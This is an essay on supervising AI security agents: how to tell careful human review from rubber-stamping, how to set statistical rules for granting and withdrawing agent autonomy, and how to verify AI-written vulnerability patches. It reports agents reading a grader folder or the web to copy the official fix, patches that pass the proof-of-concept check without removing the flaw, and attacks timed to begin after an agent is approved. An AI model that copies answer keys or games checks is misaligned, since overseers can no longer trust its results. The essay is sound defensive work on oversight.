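Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That could mean that the agent is nearly always right, or that nobody is reading the requests. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are right and *m* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers approve. If they approve every right one, the approval rate is

*A* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*

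A 97% approval rate can come from an agent that is right 97% of the time and a reviewer who catches every mistake, or from an agent that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who approves 85% of its mistakes. In the second case, 17 of every 100 proposals are wrong but still go ahead.

The team can measure *m* directly by planting proposals it knows to be wrong. If reviewers approve 17 of 20 planted mistakes, *m* is about 85%. Rearranging the formula gives *q* = (*A* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), which puts the agent's accuracy at about 80%. This estimate is rough, and it becomes useless when *m* is close to *A*. If *m* were 95%, the estimate would fall to 40%. It also assumes that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

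A SOC team could test its reviewers by taking an old incident, pairing it with a plausible wrong proposal and putting it in the approval queue. Some proposals should isolate a healthy machine, and others should close an alert about a real attack. Airport security has used a similar method for decades. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) traces it to the 1990s, when researchers began superimposing images of threats on X-rays of passengers' bags. In a SOC, the software must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it, and notify the reviewer immediately afterwards that it was a test. A planted case must never replace a live alert, and reviewers have to treat every case as real, because dismissing an actual attack as a test would be worse than failing a test.

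Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest giving reviewers who miss tests a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Recording a decision first takes longer, so a team might require it only for a random sample of reviews. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. Reporting results by shift rather than by person would reduce that risk.

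Requesting fewer approvals may also help. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference may arise because plans give people more to object to, but a SOC could still try asking for one decision on a whole containment plan instead of a separate decision on each step.

### Replacing the approver with a second AI

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic AI check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't drop as sessions got longer. People caught only six commands that the check missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, so an inattentive person added almost nothing. The check was designed to stop destructive commands in coding, which is easier than deciding whether an intruder is on a server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes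 to production infrastructure themselves.

A second agent may also check less carefully because it is part of a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for all agents in each comparison. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, balancing missed cases against cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 to 36 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

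The sepsis transcripts suggest this was because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but much less on the news task. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and whether they were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, helped more often. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

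None of these teams handled security incidents, but an agent that only approves other agents' proposals looks more like the reviewers that failed than the safety lead that helped. A SOC that tries an approving agent should make it responsible for the outcome of the whole response and give it its own search tools, so it can check the evidence instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

Two models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Using models from different developers may not solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average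 correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.77 between their misses, both would miss about 3.9%, so the reviewer would catch only about a fifth of the attacks the agent missed. That comparison used old models and tested forecasting rather than alert triage, so a team should measure the overlap on its own alerts. It can give the AI reviewer the same planted proposals it gives people, including some with prompt injection in the evidence, because both models will read whatever the attacker wrote.

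## How much evidence justifies wider authority, and when to withdraw it

Suppose the phishing agent proposed 600 permanent deletions during its supervised trial, and an independent second review found that 2 of the messages were legitimate. The observed error rate is 0.33%, but an agent with a higher true error rate could also have made only two mistakes by luck. Before letting the agent delete mail on its own, the team needs to know how high its true error rate could plausibly be.

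### How many clean cases are enough

The calculation is simplest for an agent that made no errors. If its true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/*n* version to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications at all.

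A common rule lets AI agents stop asking for approval after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean cases cannot exclude an error rate as high as 25.9%. Ten cases are therefore too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails, though this doesn't mean that the next action has a one in four chance of being wrong.

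Each error raises the number of cases needed:

| To show an error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 cases | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The phishing agent made two errors in 600 cases, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1.05%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 628 cases with no further errors. At 200 deletions a day, the best estimate is two wrong deletions every three days, but the record is also consistent with two a day.

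### Why similar cases count for less

The formula assumes that each case is a separate test of the agent's judgement. Phishing messages rarely are, because an attacker sends the same email to many people. If the 600 messages came from 30 campaigns of 20 messages each, an agent that judged one message in a campaign correctly probably judged the other 19 correctly too.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, *r*. It is 0 if messages in the same campaign are no more alike than messages in different ones, and 1 if the agent always gets a whole campaign right or wrong together. With groups of size *g*, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is about

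*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 600 messages are equivalent to 600 / 10.5, or about 57 independent cases. Even with no errors, 57 cases would leave an upper bound of 5.1% on the error rate, or about ten wrong deletions a day, and two errors raise that bound.

Two errors are too few to estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count each campaign as one case, which leaves 30 cases and an upper bound of at least 9.5%. The same applies to isolating machines. If one faulty software update sets off alerts on 40 laptops, the agent's response to all 40 counts as one case.

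### When acting alone costs less than waiting

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error causes and how much review time and delay the approval step adds. The earlier rule for acting at once assumed that a person, once reached, decides instantly and always correctly. Without those assumptions, the rule must also include *c*, the value of the reviewer's time spent on one proposal, and *m*, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. *W* is still the harm from a wrong action, and *L* the harm from delaying a correct one.

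If the agent acts alone, the expected cost per proposal is *eW*. If it waits, the cost is *c* + (1 − *e*)*L* + *emW*, because the organisation pays for every review, delays every correct action and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

*e* < (*c* + *L*) / ((1 − *m*)*W* + *L*)

This assumes that reviewers never reject a correct proposal. If they sometimes do, waiting costs more.

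We can apply the rule to the two phishing actions, again with invented values for harm. One unit is the harm from quarantining one genuine message. The delay is short and falls in office hours, so it does much less harm than the overnight wait considered earlier. In this example, reviewers miss half of the wrong proposals, close to the rate Bono found when Microsoft's agent wrongly called an email malicious.

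| | Quarantine | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong action (*W*) | 1 | 20 |
| Harm from delay (*L*) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reviewer's time (*c*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Errors the reviewer misses (*m*) | 50% | 50% |
| Act alone if the error rate is below | 25% | 0.5% |

Quarantining and deleting a message both depend on judging whether it is phishing, but deletion needs an error rate 50 times lower. Delaying deletion does no harm because the message is already in quarantine, so autonomous deletion would save only the reviewer's time. The record meets the standard for quarantine even if each campaign counts as one case, but it doesn't meet the standard for deletion even if all 600 messages count separately.

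It makes sense to wait until the upper bound on the agent's error rate falls below 0.5%, even though the best estimate, 0.33%, is already below it. The team can easily keep approving deletions for another quarter and learn much more about the error rate. If the team could never revisit the decision, there would be a fair case for using the best estimate, because the rule is about expected costs. Bringing the upper bound below 0.5% would take 598 independent cases without an error.

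Perversely, the formula also makes wider authority easier to justify when review is worse. If reviewers miss 90% of errors instead of 50%, the threshold for deletion rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, because careless approval is hardly better than none. A team in this position should fix the review before concluding that the agent deserves more freedom. Quicker review lowers the threshold. If an administrator can check 40 messages on one screen and *c* falls to 0.01, deletion needs an error rate below 0.1%, and the team may as well keep the administrator.

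### What makes a good record misleading

Repeating a test until the agent passes makes it easy to promote a bad agent. Suppose a team requires 299 consecutive cases without an error and restarts the count whenever the agent fails. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A weakness of the rule that Taneja and Weber propose is that an agent with exactly the tolerated error rate always earns promotion eventually. For actions with a tolerated error rate of 5%, the rule requires 59 consecutive clean approvals, and any rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 5% error rate would need 392 approvals on average, and present this as a measure of reviewers' workload. At 200 actions a day, such an agent would be promoted in about two days on average.

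A team can avoid the problem by fixing the number of cases and the review date in advance. If it wants to check results every day, it can use a test designed for that. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a running score that rises a little with each clean case and falls much more with each error. The agent passes when the score reaches a set threshold. For an agent expected to err 0.2% of the time, ruling out a 1% error rate with this test takes 373 clean cases, instead of 299 with a fixed-size test, and each error adds about 201 more. Testing several action classes also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If 100 classes were all slightly too unreliable to promote, about five would pass at 95% confidence.

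The approval step can also distort the agent's record. Taneja and Weber point out that if reviewers reject the bad proposals and the team counts only the approved ones, a clean record is evidence about the reviewers rather than the agent. The team should therefore score all of the agent's original proposals, including the rejected ones, using the independent judgements described for live trials.

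#### Changes to the agent or its surroundings

An agent's track record is evidence only about the agent that produced it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list changes that can make an earlier grant of authority out of date, including a new model, new instructions, an added tool, a helper agent, stored memory and a new phase of the task. Because memory counts, an agent that saves lessons from past tickets can change without anyone installing anything. A grant can also become out of date when the agent stays the same but its work becomes more consequential, such as when it moves from testing software to releasing it.

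Moving an agent to new systems raises a similar problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats evidence from a test environment as specific to that environment. For example, an agent that has worked only on office laptops has no record on factory equipment, even if it did well on the laptops.

When a system's operating setting changes, its old record still counts as evidence, but it can't make up for too little evidence from the new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much old evidence adds for self-driving cars under cautious assumptions. In its example, 200 failure-free driving scenarios in the new setting gave 84.4% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised that only to about 89.9%, and more old scenarios would hardly have raised it further.

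After a model change, the agent should go back to needing approval while the team retests it. The team can rerun its private test set and the planted-instruction tests, then replay recent live alerts through both versions and have people judge every case where the versions disagree, along with a sample where they agree. A replay quickly shows whether the new version has lost an old skill, but not how it handles alerts that neither version has seen, so the agent still needs a new record on live alerts before it acts alone again.

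#### Attackers who wait

All these bounds assume that future cases resemble past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them differ. Singh considers an attacker who can alter what an agent reads but waits until the agent has passed its assessment. No test can catch this attacker beforehand, because there is no attack yet to detect. In trials with a simulated banking assistant, attacks that began after approval caused an average of 1.98 extra security violations for every four tasks. In another experiment, a language model timed the attacks by inferring from noisy clues when the agent had passed.

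With continued monitoring that could permanently withdraw the agent's approval, violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. Part of the drop came from the agent doing fewer tasks after losing its approval. A SOC should expect the same trade-off and needs people ready to take over the agent's work.

### A rule for promotion and demotion

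Suppose the team is deciding whether to let the phishing agent quarantine messages without approval. The cost rule would allow a 25% error rate, but employees would not tolerate repeatedly losing genuine mail, so the team sets the limit at 5%. It counts each campaign as one case.

A test could require 59 campaigns with no errors, but an agent with a 1% error rate, well within the 5% limit, would pass only 55% of the time. It would pass 76% of the time if the test allowed one error in 93 campaigns, and about 96% of the time if it allowed four in 181. An agent with a 5% error rate has no more than a 5% chance of passing any of the three tests, so the main benefit of a larger sample is that a good agent is less likely to fail by chance. At 15 campaigns a week, 181 campaigns would take about 12 weeks.

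The full rule might read:

- Before the trial, the person accountable for the workflow writes down the error limit, the number of cases, the errors allowed and the review date.
- On that date and no earlier, the same person decides whether to raise the agent by one level for this action only. If there are too few cases, the count continues to the next date.
- Anyone on shift can demote the agent immediately if it acts outside its limits, follows a planted instruction or does harm that nobody can undo.
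- After promotion, people judge a random sample of 181 campaigns each quarter, and six errors return the agent to needing approval.
- A change of model, instructions, tools or systems also returns it to needing approval until the retest is complete.
- After a failed review or a demotion, the team has to find and fix the cause before starting a new count.

An agent with a 1% error rate would reach six errors, the threshold for demotion, in about 1% of quarters, and an agent with a 5% error rate would reach it in about 89%. The gap between four errors for promotion and six for demotion keeps an agent near the limit from moving up and down every quarter.

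Other published rules also make promotion slower than demotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends three to eight review cycles before each promotion, and lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval. However, the number of cycles means little without the number of cases in each. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires a named human's authorisation and a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three periods earlier. Taken literally, the required decline would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period, since its rate can't fall below zero.

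### Testing two published designs

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, which range from read-only access to full access with audits afterwards. To enter the top tier, an agent must stay above 96 for the whole window.

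Fifty actions are too few for that. Even 50 actions without an error leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate, and an agent can qualify for full access without a perfect record. AWS also caps the safety score according to how often operators reject the agent's proposals, so an 8% rejection rate limits that score to 92. An agent with 4 of its 50 proposals rejected would still score 96.4 overall and qualify for full access, if each rejection counts as an inaccuracy and everything else is perfect. Four errors in 50 give an upper bound of about 17% on the error rate.

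Nobody approves a top-tier agent's actions in advance, so there may be few rejections to lower its score. If only accuracy declined, it would have to fall to 64% before the score dropped to 91, where demotion begins. The agent could be demoted much sooner for falling below a separate safety minimum, but AWS gives no figure for that minimum.

The score also covers the whole agent rather than each class of action. An agent in the lowest tier can only read and list, so it earns permission to write by reading well, and a busy agent might complete 50 reads in minutes.

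The rest of the design is stronger. AWS enforces permissions outside the agent, demotes the agent immediately on detecting prompt injection, and tests every change to the agent's instructions, configuration or tools before release. One unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. AWS also inserts test cases with known answers into live traffic. A team could keep these controls and replace the 50-action score with a separate count for each action class, using sample sizes from the table above.

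Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix uses a simpler trigger: an agent's autonomy is reconsidered when people undo two of its actions in a quarter. How strict this is depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent that takes 20 actions a quarter and is wrong 10% of the time would avoid a review in about 39% of quarters, while one that takes 200 actions and is wrong only 1% of the time would trigger a review in about 60%. The matrix's sample row for isolating computers also allows promotion after one quarter in which all isolations were accurate, but 20 accurate isolations still leave a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate.

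Two reversed actions is a sensible threshold for starting a discussion, and it is easy to remember. It suits rare, high-impact actions, where two mistakes deserve a meeting whatever the error rate. For frequent, low-impact actions, a team should use an error rate instead. In either case, the team shouldn't rely on reversed actions alone, because they don't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Errors too rare to count

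The worst errors, such as erasing every mailbox in the company, must be so rare that no trial could measure them. Showing that an agent makes such an error less than once in a million actions would take about three million actions without one, or 41 years at 200 a day. Other industries have long faced the same problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver.

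Simulation can supply more cases, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, warn that doubts about the test then become more important. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much such doubts matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models meet their claimed rate of one accident per ten million flights, but the other 10% have one per hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces about a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident on each flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the claim is wrong.

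So counting can't justify letting an agent take an action that might ruin the company. The answer is to limit what the agent can do, so that the organisation can survive its worst error. Zhang and Zhang argue that any system that expands an agent's authority for good performance must also set a ceiling that no performance can raise. In Taneja and Weber's design, 13 of 33 action classes always need approval, including destructive commands and access to credentials. For the phishing agent, the mail system could allow at most 200 quarantines a day and keep each message for 60 days. Staff would then have to restore at most 200 messages for any one day, whatever the agent's error rate, as long as someone notices the errors within 60 days.

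A ceiling works only if the software can recognise the actions it is supposed to stop. Taneja and Weber disguised dangerous commands in eight ways, and their own gate caught an average of 52%. It caught none when the agent downloaded a program with one command and ran it with another. That is another reason to withhold the credential for permanent deletion. A daily limit also doesn't prevent a single disastrous action, such as isolating the only DNS server, so the team has to exclude critical targets by name.

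Below the ceiling, an agent's limits can widen as its record of clean cases grows. Bishop and colleagues analyse this approach for self-driving cars, where starting with a small fleet keeps the early risk low and its safe operation provides evidence for expanding it. They estimate the chance of completing a set amount of future operation without an accident, which takes far less evidence than proving a tiny accident rate. A simple version of this calculation shows how slowly authority should expand. If every error rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, an agent with 299 clean cases has only an even chance of handling the next 300 without an error.

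Critics of staged rollouts object that the first stage exposes the public to a risk nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. This objection is serious for self-driving cars, whose early mistakes can kill people, but much weaker for quarantining email. A security team can keep the objection weak by starting with actions it has already practised undoing.

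## Checking that a code patch removes the vulnerability

In the phishing case, the intruder took over the server through an unpatched flaw. If that flaw is in the company's own payroll application, no supplier will fix it, and the company may ask an agent to write the patch. The promotion rules above require judging each case as right or wrong, which is much harder for patches than for emails. A mail administrator can open a quarantined message and see that it is genuine, but a bad patch can look like a good one until someone finds another way to exploit the flaw, usually after the team has closed the ticket.

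These are the main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The patched program builds, meaning that the source code still compiles into a working program.
2. The known proof of concept (PoC), the input that showed the flaw could be triggered, no longer works.
3. The project's regression tests pass, so the functions they cover still work.
4. The developer's test passes. This is a test that the software's own maintainers added with their fix.
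5. Variant exploits, which reach the same flaw by another route, fail.
6. Fuzzing, in which software feeds the program huge numbers of random inputs, finds nothing new.
7. A person who knows the code reviews the cause of the flaw and agrees that the patch removes it.

Later checks generally take more effort, so it makes sense to run them in this order and stop at the first failure. However, passing a later check doesn't guarantee that a patch would pass the earlier ones. A patch can fail the fourth check and pass the fifth, because the developer's test often covers how the program should behave, while variant exploits test only whether an attacker can still get in.

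### One PHP bug and two patches

In PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, the range() function returns the list of values between two endpoints, so range(1, 5) returns the numbers from 1 to 5. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a bug in this function. When given a decimal number and an empty array, as in range(9.9, []), PHP treated both as text, read memory that didn't hold any text, and crashed. The code checked for text by adding the internal codes for the two inputs' types, and some mixed pairs gave a misleading total.

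PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which keeps the sum but raises an error just before the dangerous step unless both values are text.

Both patches build. That says very little, since a patch that made range() return an empty list every time would build too.

Both also stop the PoC. Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times because some flaws trigger only occasionally. If a PoC works on three runs in ten, the chance that it fails ten times in a row on vulnerable code is only 3%, but if it works on one run in ten, the chance is 35%. A team should therefore measure how often the PoC works on the old version, in the same test setup, before trusting that its failure on the new version means the patch worked. Even a PoC that works every time tests only one input.

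Both patches also pass PHP's regression tests. Those tests passed before the bug was fixed, so they didn't cover the broken part of range().

Only the developers' test distinguishes the two patches. In a call such as range(9.9, '0'), PHP is supposed to accept the numeric text and convert it to a number. The developers added a test that makes this call and checks the exact list it returns. Their own patch passes, but the defensive patch fails because it raises an error instead of returning the list.

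In this example, the defensive patch broke valid calls, but nothing suggests that an attacker could still crash PHP. A team that runs the developer's tests should record whether a patch broke valid behavior or left the vulnerability open, because a payroll page that returns an error calls for a very different response from a payroll server that an intruder can still enter.

### How often patches fail the developer's test

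Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go or Rust. They gave three Claude models the same tools and a description of each bug, and checked the resulting patches.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Share of PoC successes that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
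| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the PoC for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches, about a third (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%), failed the developer's test. The models' results on the regression tests barely differed.

Some of the 33 failures may not be open vulnerabilities, because not all of the developers' tests check the root cause. Some check nearby behaviour, as in the PHP case, and others check that the patch follows the project's own conventions. A test can also be too narrow and reject a good fix the maintainers hadn't thought of, or too weak to detect an incomplete fix. Le and colleagues make most of these points. They also left out bugs whose fixes came without a useful test, so their sample probably over-represents well-maintained projects.

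They call a patch that blocks the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. I would make a weaker claim, if only because blocking the one exploit in circulation for a flaw under active attack gives defenders time to write a full fix, as long as the ticket stays open.

 

A newly discovered flaw has no developer's test, because nobody has fixed it yet. Such tests are therefore mainly useful for trying out an agent on bugs that the company has already fixed. For a new flaw, someone who knows the software has to write an equivalent test. Before seeing the agent's patch, that person should list valid inputs close to the dangerous one and the correct result for each. For range(), the list would include inputs that mix numbers and text.

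*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark for flaws in Python programs, pairs exploit tests with functional tests. A team has to score the two types of test together for each flaw. An agent that passes 80% of the exploit tests and 80% of the functional tests may have passed both for anywhere from 60% to 80% of the flaws. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) scored 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws on both security and function. It found that 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed on both counts. Nearly a quarter of the patches could therefore have passed if they had been scored on only one of the two.

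### Leaked answers and colliding tests

A weakness of testing an agent on old bugs is that the fixes are public. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls after reading the bug description. It later reported that its patch followed the same approach and cited the page. In another run, the agent had the project's full change history. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue, so the agent looked up how the developers had fixed that one and copied the change almost line for line. A human developer would reasonably have done the same, but the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw nobody has fixed before.

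A third agent could read one of the scoring software's folders. A settings file there gave the location of the official patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

Other faults make an agent look worse than it is. One agent correctly fixed a bug in a Go web framework, then improved an existing test to cover the fix, as its instructions required. The maintainers had changed the same test file. When the scoring software tried to add their version, the edits conflicted, and the software recorded a failure without running the test. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts can affect up to about 32% of cases in a run. Their software avoids this by restoring the affected test files before adding the maintainers' tests, which also stops an agent from passing by weakening or deleting a test.

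Delays can also look like a lack of skill. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to have a second model check each command for safety, but the test setup had no connection to that model, so each command waited about 120 seconds before running. An agent that ran out of time on a large project would have appeared unable to fix the bug.

The task instructions also affect the results. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised its PoC success on the C and C++ bugs from 72% to 92%, but its success on the developer's tests only from 28% to 36% (seven bugs to nine). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) draws on these findings to suggest questions for vendors, including whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what the prompt told it about building the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts.

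A company testing an agent on the company's own past bugs should isolate the test environment and the answers, as it would for a simulated incident, and also remove the change history. These steps don't remove what the model learned in training. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on average 25% of agents' patches for public C and C++ flaws closely resembled the developers' own. This doesn't prove copying, since many of these flaws have one natural fix, such as checking a length before reading. To reduce the influence of memorized fixes, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and altered the surrounding code. Memorization is less likely with a company's private code, unless the company has used that code to train a model.

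### Other routes to the same flaw

Shen and colleagues describe a patch that stops the PoC but leaves the vulnerability in place in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a single array. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, one unusual type of assignment produced 15 arguments without packing them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the location of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

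The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, where the crash happened. The agent added a check there, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array, while the developers corrected the compiler. The agent's check stopped the PoC, but other routines read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the bad read. If the first argument happened to be an array, the new check passed and the program silently continued with the wrong values.

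Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 tasks. It stopped the PoC in 97.3% of them, and 81% of its patches changed a function named in the crash report. In 92 tasks, the developers had made their fix outside the functions named in the report. In 64% of those tasks, the agent still changed a function named in the report and passed.

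PatchBench has 213 tasks in which the right fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on it. The top three each stopped more than 97% of the original proof-of-concept (PoC) inputs. Their success rates fell to 75–82% when the testers tried several crashing inputs for each flaw, and to roughly half when the patched program also had to behave like a correctly fixed version on harmless inputs. Averaged across all 11 agents, scoring with only the original PoC overstated success by a factor of 1.83. For 67 of the tasks, no agent found a correct fix, and raising the budget stopped helping well before it reached five times the normal limit.

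These results include much newer models than Le and colleagues tested, and patches still sometimes stop the PoC without fixing the flaw. But PatchBench deliberately leaves out easier flaws. Only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks (31%) had their fix outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent working through an ordinary mix of bugs should succeed more than half the time.

A team can test a patch by repeatedly searching for new ways to exploit the same flaw. *P2Patch* (2026) starts with a working exploit and requires the agent to block it. It then attacks the patched program in search of a different way to trigger the flaw, and gives the agent any exploit that works as the next one to block. The final score uses a separate set of exploits that the agent has never seen, because an agent could block every exploit it was shown without removing the flaw they share.

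#### Every team's exploits against every patch

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested patches against a larger set of exploit variants in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. They tested each patch against every team's exploits for the same flaw, so a patch that blocked only its own team's exploit could fail against a rival's.

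The rule was partly meant to make the competition fairer. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that a team in the semifinal could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found an exploit for, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. Sharing the exploits also tested each patch more rigorously, because seven differently built systems are likely to find different ways to exploit the same flaw.

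The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, about 68% of the 63 that Zhang and colleagues count. The reliability of the teams' software had a large effect on the scores. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working, and another team lost many patch points because of a bug in the software that submitted its patches. The competition is therefore more useful as a model for judging patches than as a measure of how well AI could write them in 2025.

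The competition's penalties for inaccurate submissions were also mild, because the organisers wanted to encourage experiments. A team whose submissions were half accurate lost about 6% of its score on a challenge. A company deciding whether to let an agent install patches should penalise incorrect patches far more heavily.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the planted flaws, with working exploits, to two simpler agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over three runs, one produced a valid patch for 33 of the 63 flaws and the other for 31. To count as valid, a patch had to build, stop the exploit and pass functional tests. Two people then checked it independently, because some patches that passed these tests were still wrong. The AI fees came to about $341, and the human checking took two person-weeks. Shen and colleagues, citing this analysis, say that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta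 and Claude Code that passed every automated check were still incorrect.

Most companies can't recruit seven teams, but they can ask a tester, or an agent from another developer, to write exploits from a description of the flaw without seeing the patch. If they keep those exploits, they can rerun them whenever someone changes the patched part of the program.

### Fuzzing the patched program

A fuzzer can test a patch without a description of the flaw. It changes inputs at random, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the program, and reports any that cause a crash or a forbidden memory access. When run on a patched program, it may find a route to the flaw that no tester thought of. Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish, two of the seven finalists in DARPA's competition, ran a short round of fuzzing on their own patched programs.

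When a fuzzer finds nothing after a patch, that is evidence the patch works only if the fuzzer could have found the original flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws for up to six hours at a time, with 16 processor cores for each target. In three attempts, it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where many inputs need a more elaborate structure to get far into the program. For most of those Java flaws, a six-hour run that found nothing after a patch would have been almost no evidence that the flaw was gone.

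So the team should fuzz the unpatched version first, several times, and note how long the fuzzer takes to find the flaw. If it takes *t* hours on average, finds are equally likely at any moment, and the patch has left the flaw just as easy to reach, then the chance of hearing nothing for *T* hours is

*e*^(−*T*/*t*)

If a fuzzer takes an average of two hours to trigger the crash in the unpatched code, there is about a 5% chance that it would run for six hours without a crash even if the patch had no effect. Six hours is a minimum because a bad patch usually closes the easiest route to the bug and leaves a harder one, which takes longer to find. If the fuzzer finds a crash, running the same input on the old version shows whether the patch caused it or the bug was already there.

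Ordinary fuzzing also misses wrong answers. It wouldn't flag the defensive PHP patch, because returning an error isn't a crash. AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 bugs published by Meta, checks for wrong answers by comparing the program's internal state after the patched function returns with the state after a trusted fix (Help Net Security, *AutoPatchBench*, 2025). A new flaw has no trusted fix, so the team can instead compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs and ask the agent or a developer to explain every difference. Some differences will be correct. In mruby, the old version gave wrong results on some inputs that didn't crash, so a proper fix had to change those results.

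### Reviewing the cause

The reviewer should find where the program first went wrong and check whether the patch fixes the problem there. In mruby, the compiler failed to pack the arguments, so a patch that doesn't change the compiler would need a very good justification. The reviewer should also search for other code that depends on the same mistaken assumption. As with alerts, it helps to write down the cause before reading the agent's explanation.

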